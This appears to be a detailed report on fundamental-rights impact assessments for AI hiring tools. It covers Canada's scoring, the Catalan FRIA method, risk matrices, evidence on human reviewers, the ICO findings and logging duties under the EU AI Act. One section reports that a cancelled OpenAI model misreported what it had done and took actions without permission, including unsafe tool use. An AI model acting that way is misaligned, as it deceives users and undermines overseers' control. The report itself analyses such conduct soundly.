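Canada's federal government turns the assessment into a score. Since 2019 its departments have had to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, before they automate or partly automate a decision about people. Irigoyen and colleagues count 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation, though these numbers change as Canada revises the tool. The thresholds and duties that follow are those of early 2024.

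Each answer on risk earns points, with more points for, say, a decision whose effects are hard to reverse. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, is the raw impact score. Answers on mitigation earn points in a separate count. If the department gets at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. If it gets less than 80%, it gets no deduction at all. The result puts the system in one of four levels:

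| Level | Score | Expected effect on people | Final decision | Expert review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief | System may decide | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible | System may decide | At least one expert | None |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | A person must decide | At least one expert | Head of the department |
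| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A person must decide | At least two experts | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Departments must also publish the results. The strength of this system is that the score determines what a department must do. If a department finds a serious effect, Level III requires it to involve a human decision-maker and get a senior official's signature.

The deduction for mitigation is the weak point of the scoring. A department's ranking tool with a raw score of 55% is at Level III, so a person must make the final decision. If the department earns 80% of the mitigation points, the score falls to about 47%, which is Level II, and that requirement no longer applies. With 79% of the points, the score stays at 55% and the requirement remains. A single answer, for example about whether there is a documented process for checking data, can therefore determine whether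 anybody reads the rejected applications.

Many of the mitigation questions are about whether a process exists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) separates controls, such as documents and procedures, from tests of how a system behaves. The distinction is useful here because a department could earn most of its mitigation points from controls without finding out how many people its system wrongly rejects.

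### Rating each right separately

Another method assesses each right separately, without adding the results together. Its main author is Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, who set out the reasoning in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) and led the working group behind a model that the Catalan data protection authority published in January 2025. AZOP (2025), Croatia's data protection authority, has issued the model in Croatian. A version for EU-funded researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), followed in May 2026. That note "does not constitute official EU guidance", and Rijo points out that it doesn't mention the 2026 amendments to the AI Act. But it shows how a Commission department thinks applicants for research funding should carry out the assessment.

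For each right, the assessor rates four things as low, medium, high or very high. Probability is how likely the harm is, and exposure is how much of the identified population (here, the applicants rather than the general public) it could reach. A grid combines these two into likelihood. Gravity is how badly the harm interferes with the right, and effort is how hard it would be for the person to overcome the harm. A second grid combines these into severity, and a third combines likelihood and severity into an overall level for that right.

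The Catalan model describes each level in words. Effort is low if the person loses some time or gets annoyed, medium if she has extra costs or stress, high if she suffers, for example, economic loss, and very high if she can't overcome the harm at all. Here is how the employer might rate two rights:

| | Right to work | Right not to suffer discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Very high: it happens hundreds of times a year | Medium: it may occur, but nobody has compared groups |
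| Exposure | Very high: the tool ranks every applicant | Medium: some applicants, such as parents returning to work |
| **Likelihood** | **Very high** | **Medium** |
| Gravity | Medium: a significant loss, but one job among several | High: a serious disadvantage because of who she is |
| Effort | Medium: she can apply elsewhere, at some cost | High: other employers may use the same tool |
| **Severity** | **Medium** | **High** |

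The ratings in the first column depend on how the assessor reads the scale. The probability of a wrong rejection is "very high" if it means the chance of at least one this year, but for a particular applicant it is 4%, which could reasonably be called low. Exposure could likewise mean all 10,000 applicants the tool ranks or the 400 or so it harms. The employer should therefore write what each rating measures next to it, because otherwise it could lower both ratings next year just by measuring something else.

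Suppose the employer averaged the risks anyway, numbering the levels from 1 to 4 and multiplying likelihood by severity for each right. The right to work would score 4 × 2 = 8 and non-discrimination 2 × 3 = 6, for an average of 7. If the employer then added a third right that the tool hardly affects, with a score of 1, the average would fall to 5, although no applicant would be better off. An employer could make almost any system look safe by adding enough rights that it hardly affects.

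The Catalan model gives a legal reason for the same rule. The law protects each right independently, so a small effect on privacy can't compensate for a large one on equal treatment. Mantelero rejects a single total for all the rights for the same reason.

The method still allows trade-offs, but only after the ratings, as a separate argument about which interest should prevail. In one of the Catalan cases, a university accepted some effect on students' privacy because of the benefit to their education. The employer would have to argue that its freedom to run its business outweighs the harm to the applicants. That argument might be right, but anyone who disagreed could see it and answer it.

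### Why a risk grid can mislead

The Catalan method still uses grids within each right, and so do a great many companies. UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the usual design. One axis has bands for likelihood, the other has bands for severity, and each cell carries a label such as "low" or a score. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox published a damaging critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*

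A two-by-two grid can show the problem. It has one scale for the probability of a harm and one for the loss, each running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. A risk is low if it is below 0.5 on both scales, medium if it is above 0.5 on only one, and high if it is above 0.5 on both.

| | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First risk | 0.49 | 0.49 | Low | 0.240 |
| Second risk | 0.51 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.051 |

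Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, which gives the average loss over many repetitions. The first risk has 4.7 times the expected loss of the second but gets the lower rating. An organisation that deals with its medium risks first would therefore spend its money on the wrong risk.

Adding more bands reduces the errors but doesn't remove them. Cox found that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. Grids do worst when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is common. Cox showed that they can do worse than chance in such cases.

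He also showed that no cell along the bottom or left edge of a grid should have the top colour. Each of these cells contains risks with almost no probability or almost no loss, and so almost no expected loss. Giving one the top colour will rank some trivial risks above serious ones.

Defenders of grids can reply that expected loss is the wrong measure. Many people think that a small chance of a death deserves more attention than a near-certain nuisance with the same expected loss, and a designer may colour the edge cell red for that reason. The reply is stronger for fundamental rights, because nobody knows how to express discrimination as a number between 0 and 1, so there is no true ranking for the grid to get wrong. Malgieri and Santos, in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, call even basic terms such as "risk to fundamental rights" inherently ambiguous.

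Grids are also easy to use and explain, according to the Catalan model. It has four bands rather than three or five, partly because an even number leaves no middle option for an undecided assessor to pick. A grid gets a recruiter, a lawyer and an engineer to state how serious they think a risk is, and they may well discover that they disagree.

I find it hard to see any of this as a reason to throw away numbers that exist.

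The employer can count its wrong rejections. Suppose a change cut them from 400 to 40 a year. On the Catalan scales, probability would stay at "very high" because a wrong rejection would still be certain to happen, and exposure would stay at "very high" because the tool would still rank everyone. The Ministry of Defence guidance allows numerical bands, which offer a remedy. The employer could define its bands as under 50 wrong rejections a year, 50 to 250, 251 to 500 and more than 500. The same improvement would then lower the rating by two bands. The employer should still report the estimated number of wrong rejections next to the band's label.

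### How organisations do assessments in practice

There is much more advice on how to assess risks to rights than evidence on how organisations do it. *What could possibly go wrong?* (Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi, 2025) found a noticeable gap in research on how people identify these risks in practice. The Catalan model describes the debate on fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) as mostly political and theoretical.

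The best evidence on whether two assessors would agree comes from outside AI. In a 2013 study of risk grids for leisure activities and travel, David Ball and John Watt found that people gave vastly different ratings to the same hazard, even after long reflection. They traced the differences partly to people's worldviews. Assessors of a ranking tool have less experience to draw on than people rating familiar leisure hazards, so there is little reason to expect closer agreement. The employer can easily check by having two people rate the tool separately before they meet. If one writes "low" and the other "high", the employer learns more from the disagreement than from a compromise on "medium".

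The Catalan project is the most detailed look at real FRIAs. Its published cases cover education, managing workers, cancer treatment and a voice assistant for older people. AZOP reports that people with suitable experience could finish a first round in two or three meetings of three hours each, and concludes that the FRIA doesn't impose an excessive burden. This estimate comes from the people who designed the method, and six to nine hours of meetings can't include much testing. The employer's sample of 1,000 applications alone would take about nine times as long as a nine-hour round. A FRIA can therefore be this short mainly when someone else has already collected the evidence or when the evidence hasn't been collected at all.

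A university carried out a risk assessment while designing a platform to predict which students would drop out. It had planned to show the predictions as green, yellow or red. During the assessment, the team decided that only mentors would see individual predictions. Teachers would see figures for the whole class, so that they wouldn't unconsciously write off the weaker students, and students wouldn't see their own colour, to spare them stress. The team also left out health data and noticed that the system had no data on events such as a death in the family. The changes were easy to make during design, but would have been much harder after teachers had spent a year using the individual predictions.

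The same case shows that an assessment can miss a mistake. In the published version, yellow covers dropout probabilities from 20% to 60% and red covers those above 50%, so a student between 50% and 60% could be either colour. Several rounds of expert discussion didn't correct the overlap. The Catalan authority deserves credit for deliberately presenting the cases as participants had written them, and not as models of good practice, because tidier versions would have hidden the mistake.

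The authority also left out some cases for confidentiality, including ones where the assessment had changed the design, so the public can't tell how typical the published cases are. The public can see even less in the United States, where the federal register shows a completed assessment for few high-impact uses. Timing is a problem there too, as the Internal Revenue Service's unassessed AI uses show.

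Affected people seem to have had little part in the Catalan method's trials. AZOP describes four stages for each case: an internal analysis, usually by the data protection officer, a discussion with a FRIA specialist, a group discussion among experts from all the participating organisations, and a final internal review. The questionnaire includes a question about which groups the organisation should involve, but none of the four stages includes those groups. The experts decided that students were better off not seeing the university's predictions about them. Students might have agreed, or they might have wanted to see the predictions, if only to tell a mentor when one was wrong.

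### When the deployer marks its own work

In all these methods, the organisation that wants to use the system also rates its risks. The head of recruitment bought the ranking tool, and if she honestly rates its risk "very high", she could lose the tool and some of her reputation. She can keep the rating down without lying by choosing the interpretation of exposure that gives a lower score, re-reading 200 applications when 1,000 would have given a clear answer, or describing a harm so vaguely that nobody could detect it.

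Even a well-designed form can produce a poor assessment. In October 2026 the Catalan data protection authority (APDCAT) released free software that takes an organisation through a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in six steps, from describing the system to recalculating the risk after mitigation. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, quotes the authority's warning that the results "depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization". *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that reducing the FRIA to a checklist is tempting and dangerous.

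The deployer has to supply the facts for a risk assessment, because an outsider can't see how recruiters use the ranking when they are busy, and a regulator couldn't assess every system in the country. Self-assessment is usually defended on the grounds that nobody else knows enough, but other people can still check the conclusions the deployer draws from those facts.

The easiest way to check an assessment is to publish it. Canada requires its departments to do this, and the AI Act requires public authorities to put a summary of their FRIA in an EU database, with a non-public section for police and migration uses. Private employers mostly don't have to publish anything. Assessors have a reason to be careful if they know that a journalist or a union may read their work. But readers can only challenge what the assessment contains. A rating of "medium" for risk of bias gives them no evidence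 to question, whereas "11 of 200 rejections were wrong" lets them ask why the employer checked only 200.

Outside review is more effective if the reviewer can see the evidence. Canada requires expert review only from Level II upwards, and a department's own answers determine its level. A department that scores itself at 25% is at Level I and gets no expert review. It would be better for an outsider to check a random selection of Level I assessments too, since a department that wanted to avoid review would aim for that level.

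Consultation brings in knowledge that neither the deployer nor an expert has. The law requires little of it. The GDPR requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned only "where appropriate", and the AI Act mentions involving them only in its preamble, which Mantelero criticises as too weak. Job applicants are hard to consult because they are scattered, they have no representatives and many don't want to revisit the experience, but the employer can reach them by email. It could pay twenty people it rejected last year to review their applications with a recruiter and point out what the tool might have misread. Someone who spent four years caring for a parent will spot the problem with a "years of continuous experience" requirement faster than the head of recruitment will, and the employer can then test for it in the next sample.

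## Reducing the risks and deciding what remains acceptable

From its larger sample, the employer estimated that its tool makes roughly 300 to 510 wrong rejections a year. This is above the limit of 250, so the head of recruitment is now looking for ways to reduce the number.

### Which measures come first

Safety engineers try to remove a hazard before they ask people to be careful around it, because people get tired and take time off. Article 9 of the AI Act sets out a similar order for providers, who design the risk out where feasible, control what remains, then inform and train the deployer. A deployer can work through five steps.

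| Measure | What the employer can do | What only the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Don't use the system for this purpose | Have recruiters read every application | Rule out the use in its instructions |
| Change the design or inputs | Replace free-form CVs with a standard form | Retrain the model, fix how it reads CVs |
| Limit the scope | Rank only office jobs, send some applications straight to a recruiter | Block languages or job types it hasn't tested |
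| Add human oversight | Give reviewers time and the power to overrule the tool | Show what drove a score, build in an override |
| Inform and train | Tell applicants about the tool, train recruiters | Disclose known weaknesses and error rates |

Organisations usually give the first step too little thought. At five minutes each, reading all 10,000 applications takes 833 hours a year. With the tool, recruiters read only the 3,000 it passes, which takes 250 hours. That saves 583 hours, about a third of a full-time job, so this employer has a good reason to want the tool. A firm with 300 applicants would save less than three working days, and it's hard to see why it should take on the risk.

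Employers can't change most of the design of the AI recruitment tools they use. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which software extracts facts from a CV, turns them into numbers, scores them against the job description and produces a shortlist for a person to decide on. The employer controls what goes in and what happens to the shortlist, but not the steps between. If the provider built its tool on another company's language model, it may not know much about those steps either, and Punzi and colleagues warn that this weakens the employer's oversight.

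Removing sensitive inputs can make a model less accurate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues trained two models to predict which applicants would do well at a simple arithmetic task. The model that used gender and nationality was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the one that didn't. The second, "fair" model was fairer only with respect to gender and nationality, because it still used age and income, which few employers would want to defend as grounds for hiring.

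Limiting the tool's scope is often the best step open to a customer. Suppose 800 applicants a year have long career breaks and account for 160 of the 400 wrong rejections. The employer can send all 800 straight to a recruiter without finding out why the tool handles career breaks badly. This takes at most 67 hours and reduces the tool's wrong rejections from 400 to 240.

### Where to set the cut-off

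The employer can also move the cut-off. Assume that 2,800 of the 10,000 applicants meet the requirements. At present the tool passes 2,400 of them, along with 600 people who don't meet the requirements. Those 600 are wrong acceptances. With the same scores, other cut-offs might give these results:

| Applicants passed | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances | Hours to read those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
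| 2,000 | 1,050 | 250 | 167 |
| 3,000 | 400 | 600 | 250 |
| 4,000 | 150 | 1,350 | 333 |

Going from 3,000 to 4,000 prevents 250 wrong rejections and adds 750 wrong acceptances. This is worthwhile only if a wrong rejection is more than three times as bad as a wrong acceptance. An employer that stays at 3,000 has in effect decided that a wrong rejection is not that bad, even if nobody there has considered the question.

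No test can settle that ratio, because it is a policy choice. A wrong acceptance takes up five minutes of a recruiter's time and perhaps an interview, while a wrong rejection deprives an applicant of her chance at the job. Because the applicant bears that loss, an employer that looks only at its own budget will reject too many people. Someone needs to be responsible for choosing the ratio and recording the reasons for it, or the employer will end up with the vendor's default setting.

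A lower cut-off helps only the people just below the old one. If the tool gives someone a score near zero because she spent six years caring for a parent, it will still reject her with a cut-off of 4,000. A recruiter also has to read the extra thousand applications properly, or the recruiter will make the same mistakes the tool made before.

### What it takes to review every rejection

Suppose the employer keeps the same cut-off and has reviewers check all 7,000 rejections. They overturn 30% of the 400 wrong rejections and 2% of the 6,600 correct ones.

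- Errors corrected: 0.30 × 400 = 120
- New errors: 0.02 × 6,600 = 132
- Wrong rejections left: 400 − 120 = 280
- Time: 7,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 583 hours

The reviewers have made more errors than they corrected. The new errors do less harm, because they give unsuitable applicants a further look, which mostly wastes recruiters' time. But 280 wrong rejections remain, which is still over the limit of 250. To meet the limit, the reviewers would have to catch 37.5% of the wrong rejections.

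The bigger problem is time. Reviewing every rejection at this pace, plus the 250 hours for the applications the tool passed, takes the employer 833 hours a year. That is exactly as long as reading every application without the tool, so the employer saves no time. An employer that claims both the saving and a careful review of every rejection should explain where the hours for that review come from.

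The small percentage matters as much as the large one because correct rejections outnumber wrong ones by more than sixteen to one. If the reviewers became slightly more generous and overturned 5% of the correct rejections, they would make 330 new errors.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

The 30% is invented. Research gives little reason to assume that a real figure would be much higher.

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because agencies and vendors can point to the human who was supposed to catch the mistakes. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision at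 all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would be able to review that case before the agency went ahead.

Nobody demands such proof from recruiters who work without a tool, which is a reason to test them as well. But the case for testing a tool is stronger, because it can repeat the same mistake 10,000 times, while different recruiters make different mistakes.

The largest experiment on hiring comes from the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, and used the two kinds of model described above. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants twelve times, with the human resources professionals choosing job applicants and the bankers choosing borrowers. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen had done well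 at the arithmetic or, for the bankers, had repaid more money. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a fair model, and a third had a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men.

The researchers told participants whether their model was generic or fair, and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. With the generic model, they discriminated against women. With the fair model, the gender gap disappeared, but a bias over nationality remained.

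Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants ignored a lot of useful advice, yet the biased model still shifted their choices. Even when the model clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though following the advice would have earned most of them more money. They overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which would usually be the explanation for the biased model's influence. The AI Act mentions automation bias by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

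A newer experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* by Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), found much stronger reliance. In it, 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. With no AI, or with an unbiased one, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90% of the time. The candidates were similarly qualified, so participants could agree with the AI without choosing a weaker candidate, which may explain part of the gap between 55% and 90%.

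Neither experiment closely resembles the employer's task. The Commission's participants saw six facts about each person rather than a CV, and nobody in either study had to review thousands of rejections. But fatigue and volume are unlikely to make reviewers more careful. The evidence is good enough to rule out the common assumption that a competent person who sees biased output will recognise and correct it.

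### What British employers were doing

On 31 March 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published findings on recruitment tools from its work with over 30 employers, A&O Shearman reports. The ICO disagreed with most of the employers, who believed that their tools only supported decisions because a hiring manager looked at the scores and picked candidates by hand. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees every applicant marked red, amber or green. She has been trained to review them all, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them.

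A person made the decision for candidates rated green, but according to the ICO, the tool made it for those rated red, because the manager clicked to confirm the result without properly considering it. A decision in the UK counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", which requires someone with the authority, discretion and competence to change the result before it takes effect. The involvement has to cover every candidate. People who helped set up the scoring months earlier don't count, because they couldn't have changed the outcome for any particular candidate.

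The hypothetical employer fails this test more clearly than the manager, because nobody there looks at the 7,000. Some real employers do the same. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff automated rejections entirely.

ICO's *Key findings* acknowledges a tension between efficiency and human involvement, most noticeable in rejections. The regulator lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in each decision or let the tool decide and provide the legal safeguards for automated decisions, including a way to contest them. The second option may be more honest for an employer that can't spare 583 hours for the first. A hiring manager's quick glance mostly hides the software's role from applicants, who could at least challenge a rejection if they knew that software had made it.

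These findings are about process. The ICO didn't name tools or study outcomes, so its work doesn't show how many suitable people the employers turned away, or how many of them would have got through with a proper reading. Many of the employers couldn't have known either, because they hadn't fully assessed whether their tools were fair, though a few regularly reviewed their outcomes for bias.

### What makes review work better

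**Independent information** has the best experimental support. A reviewer who sees "rejected, 31 out of 100" before she opens a CV will tend to look for reasons to agree. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's suggestion, for example by making them decide first. In their experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but people liked the most effective designs least. The employer should probably hide the scores even though its recruiters are likely to complain.

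Reviewers' **authority** to override the AI has to come from their employer. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the Commission's participants, people saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. A line in the manual permitting overrides won't achieve much if the head of recruitment has praised the tool in every staff meeting. She could instead tell reviewers that she expects them to overturn about one rejection in eighteen, the tool's actual error rate.

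Nobody has established how much **time** a reviewer needs for each case, but the employer can calculate how much is available and rule out workloads that leave too little. A recruiter with one week to review 7,000 rejections has about 20 seconds for each.

**Measured override rates** show whether the other three are working, as long as the employer measures the right thing. In the example, reviewers overturn 252 of 7,000 rejections, or 3.6%. More than half of those overrides are mistakes and 280 wrong rejections remain, yet the rate might reassure a manager because it isn't far below the true error rate of 5.7%. To measure how many wrong rejections the reviewers catch, she could take 100 old applications that the tool had rejected but two recruiters had independently judged suitable, and mix them unmarked into the pile. If the reviewers rescue 30, their catch rate is 30%. A second batch of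 clearly unsuitable applications would show how often they overturn correct rejections.

Courts look at similar features to decide whether people were really involved in a decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, lists what persuaded an Austrian court that they were. Among other things, the organisation had trained its advisers to make independent assessments, scrutinised results routinely, kept records and discussed outcomes with the people concerned. The list is useful to an employer that wants to comply with the law, but it isn't evidence that the advisers caught more errors. No experiment described here tested a full package of these features on real job applications.

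### Accepting the risk that remains

Residual risk is what's left once the measures are in place, and someone has to accept it or refuse it. The head of recruitment can now set out the options:

| Option | Suitable applicants still wrongly rejected because of the tool | Recruiter hours |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tool as it is | 400 | 250 |
| Review every rejection | 280 | 833 |
| Send career breaks to recruiters | 240 | up to 317 |
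| Lower the cut-off to pass 4,000 | 150 | 333 |
| Drop the tool | 0 | 833 |

Recruiters will also reject some suitable people whose applications they read, and the table does not include them. The zero in the last row is therefore too low, and the employer should test its recruiters before relying on it.

Two options meet the limit of 250 wrong rejections a year while keeping most of the saving, but the lower cut-off meets it more securely than the career-break rule. Suppose the employer tries each option and has recruiters re-read 1,000 of the tool's rejections. The plausible range would be about 100 to 220 wrong rejections a year with the lower cut-off, which is entirely within the limit, and about 175 to 330 with the career-break rule. Whether the career-break rule is acceptable depends on whether the limit applies to the best estimate or to the top of the range, which the employer should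 have decided before seeing the results.

If the employer wants to go over the limit, the person who approves this should have the power to stop the tool and should not be the one who benefits most from it. The head of recruitment benefits from the saved hours, so her signature isn't enough. An operations director might accept up to 280 wrong rejections until 30 June, on condition that reviewers don't see the scores and that nobody uses the tool for warehouse jobs. The record should give the estimate and its range, the measures already tried and the director's reasons for not doing more. It should also say that the acceptance ends early if the provider releases a new version.

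The expiry date matters because temporary exceptions tend to become permanent. When the acceptance expires, the employer has to stop using the tool or find someone willing to sign again after seeing newer figures. But a signature can't make unlawful discrimination lawful, and the applicants who bear the risk never agreed to it.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Developers of AI models make the same kind of decision before a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, includes the reasons given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't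 done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up something valuable by cancelling its launch. It said it would work on the safety of future models instead. A company that cancels a launch days or weeks beforehand evidently applies some standard that can stop a release, and many organisations could not show that their own acceptance process has one.

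The standard itself is much less clear. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The public knows which two kinds of behaviour counted against the model and that it compared unfavourably with its predecessor, but not what the pass mark was, how far the model fell short or who had the final say. It's also unclear whether OpenAI requires a fixed level of honesty or only that a new model be no worse than the last one. For the employer, the first kind of rule would be "no more than 250 wrong rejections" and the second would be "no more than last year", which would allow 400 indefinitely.

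It is also unclear whether the bar was written down before the tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main safety rules, in August. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, the company also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue certain training runs on their most advanced models. It describes the framework for this as still in progress. A decision not to release a model also does not settle how the company may use it internally, which carries different risks.

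Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one making it. The strongest support for his view may be OpenAI's own 2025 framework, which said the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). This has a commercial logic, since holding back achieves less if a rival releases something just as dangerous. But it makes the acceptable level of risk depend partly on the least careful competitor, as if the employer raised its limit from 250 to 400 because another firm had stopped checking its rejections.

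## Keeping records that let an outsider check a decision

Nobody outside OpenAI can check how far its cancelled model fell short. A rejected job applicant likewise cannot check the employer's decision unless the employer kept the right records.

A decision is auditable if someone who wasn't there could establish what the system did, why, and who acted on the result. The draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines auditability as the ability to collect the necessary evidence about a system's operation and use, and to make it available for an audit.

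*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which makes the system's workings understandable to people. An employer could publish a clear description of the tool it uses to rank job applicants, and the tool could give recruiters reasons for every score, but nobody could check a rejection from last March if the employer had kept neither the application nor the score. Conversely, an outsider who has the inputs, the outputs and the version of the tool that produced them can learn a lot about the tool even if nobody understands its inner workings.

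### System records and decision records

System records describe the tool and change only when the tool or its use changes. The employer's system records cover the tool's purpose, what the vendor disclosed about its data, the employer's own tests, the date each version went live, every change to the cut-off, and who approved what. Decision records have one entry for each applicant, which comes to 10,000 a year.

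An outsider needs both the decision record, which shows that version 4.2 scored an applicant, and the system records, which show whether anyone tested that version before using it.

Suppose the employer has recruiters check every rejection with the scores hidden. This is the record for one applicant whom the tool and the recruiter both wrongly rejected:

| Field | Entry | What nobody could answer without it |
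|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 04417, scored 3 March, 09:14 | Which rules applied to her on that day? |
| Version and configuration | Ranking tool 4.2, office-jobs profile, settings file 17 | Did a fault later found in one version affect her? |
| Inputs as received | Her CV as uploaded, plus the data the tool extracted: "experience 5 years; last 6 years none" | Did the tool misread her CV, or read it correctly and mark her down? |
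| Output and cut-off | Score 31, cut-off 58 | Was she a near miss? |
| What the reviewer saw | CV without the score, open for 19 seconds | Did the reviewer have the information and time to disagree? |
| What the reviewer did | Recruiter 07 confirmed the rejection, no reason given | Who decided, and on what grounds? |
| Notice | Standard email, version 6, sent 5 March | When did she find out, and did anyone tell her about the tool? |

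An employer that wants to save space might keep the extracted data and delete the CV. An outsider would then see an applicant with a six-year gap, and the tool would seem to have worked. Only the CV would show that she kept a shop's books part-time while caring for her father, which the software missed.

If nobody reads the rejections, the reviewer fields should contain the word "nobody", because a blank could also mean that the employer lost the record. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European logging standard, likewise defines an event to include an expected change that doesn't happen.

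Having a logging system doesn't prove that anyone can use the logs. In their list of checks for the AI Act, Buscemi and colleagues classify all four record-keeping items (logs, version control, the history of models and data, and retention rules) as controls, not tests. An employer could pass all four without ever reconstructing a decision. A more convincing test would be to give someone from the finance department ten randomly chosen rejections from last year and ask her to answer the questions in the table.

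### Recording what the reviewer changed

A record that a recruiter clicked "confirm" doesn't show what she checked. Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, propose a more detailed record for decisions about how to label industrial data. AI agents give arguments for each possible label, and every argument has a source and a score. A reviewer can accept, reject, change or add arguments. The system keeps the original arguments, including rejected ones, along with the reviewer's name and reasons.

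In the worked example, an air-conditioning unit has failed under warranty, and the cause is either a drifting sensor or a loose linkage. The agents' arguments give the sensor a score of 0.907 and the linkage 0.839. The reviewer rejects one argument because it relies on a service bulletin that doesn't cover this serial number. She then adds a technician's note that a new sensor had not fixed the fault. The sensor's score drops to −1.016, so the linkage now scores higher. Anyone who reads the record later can see which argument she removed and why, and can recalculate the result from the stored scores without running a model.

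The same design would let a recruiter strike out "no experience for six years" and add "part-time bookkeeping, see page 2". Typing a reason takes perhaps 20 seconds, or about 39 hours a year for 7,000 rejections. The employer could halve the typing by asking for reasons only when a recruiter overrules the tool, but that would make agreeing with the tool easier than overruling it.

In another example from Akhtar and Freeman, two labels score 0.045 and 0.044, but the prototype rescales these for display as 1.00 and 0.99. A reviewer could easily mistake a near tie between two weak candidates for high confidence. The decision record should therefore contain what the reviewer saw on screen as well as the underlying scores.

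There is little evidence for this design. Both examples use synthetic data, and nobody has measured whether the records improve decisions or how much work they add. Akhtar works for MongoDB, whose database the prototype uses. The prototype also overwrites an argument when a reviewer edits it a second time, although the design requires a history that nobody can overwrite. Akhtar and Freeman point out that being able to reconstruct a decision doesn't make it correct.

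### The legal minimum

The AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor its product after sale, and help the deployer monitor the system in operation. These purposes do not include letting someone check an individual decision, such as an applicant's rejection.

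The Article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match. The Article has no such list for hiring tools. *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, advises using the system's purpose and risk assessment to decide what to log.

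CEN's draft interprets traceability under Article 12 narrowly. The logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A tool that wrongly rejects 400 people a year could pass that check if it has behaved the same way since the vendor sold it.

Under Article 26, the deployer must keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as they are under its control. If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the employer may control few of them. The vendor must likewise keep the logs it controls, but the employer still needs a contract that lets it see them. The tool's logs won't include the rejection email or a review done in another program, so the employer has to add these under the same case number.

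Six months is too short for many discrimination claims:

- **Germany.** Under the General Equal Treatment Act, a rejected applicant normally has two months from the rejection to claim compensation in writing. She then has three months to sue. If she uses all five months, the employer could delete the logs one month into the lawsuit.
- **France.** The Labour Code allows five years from when the discrimination came to light. An employer that deletes its logs after six months would have none for at least the last four and a half years.
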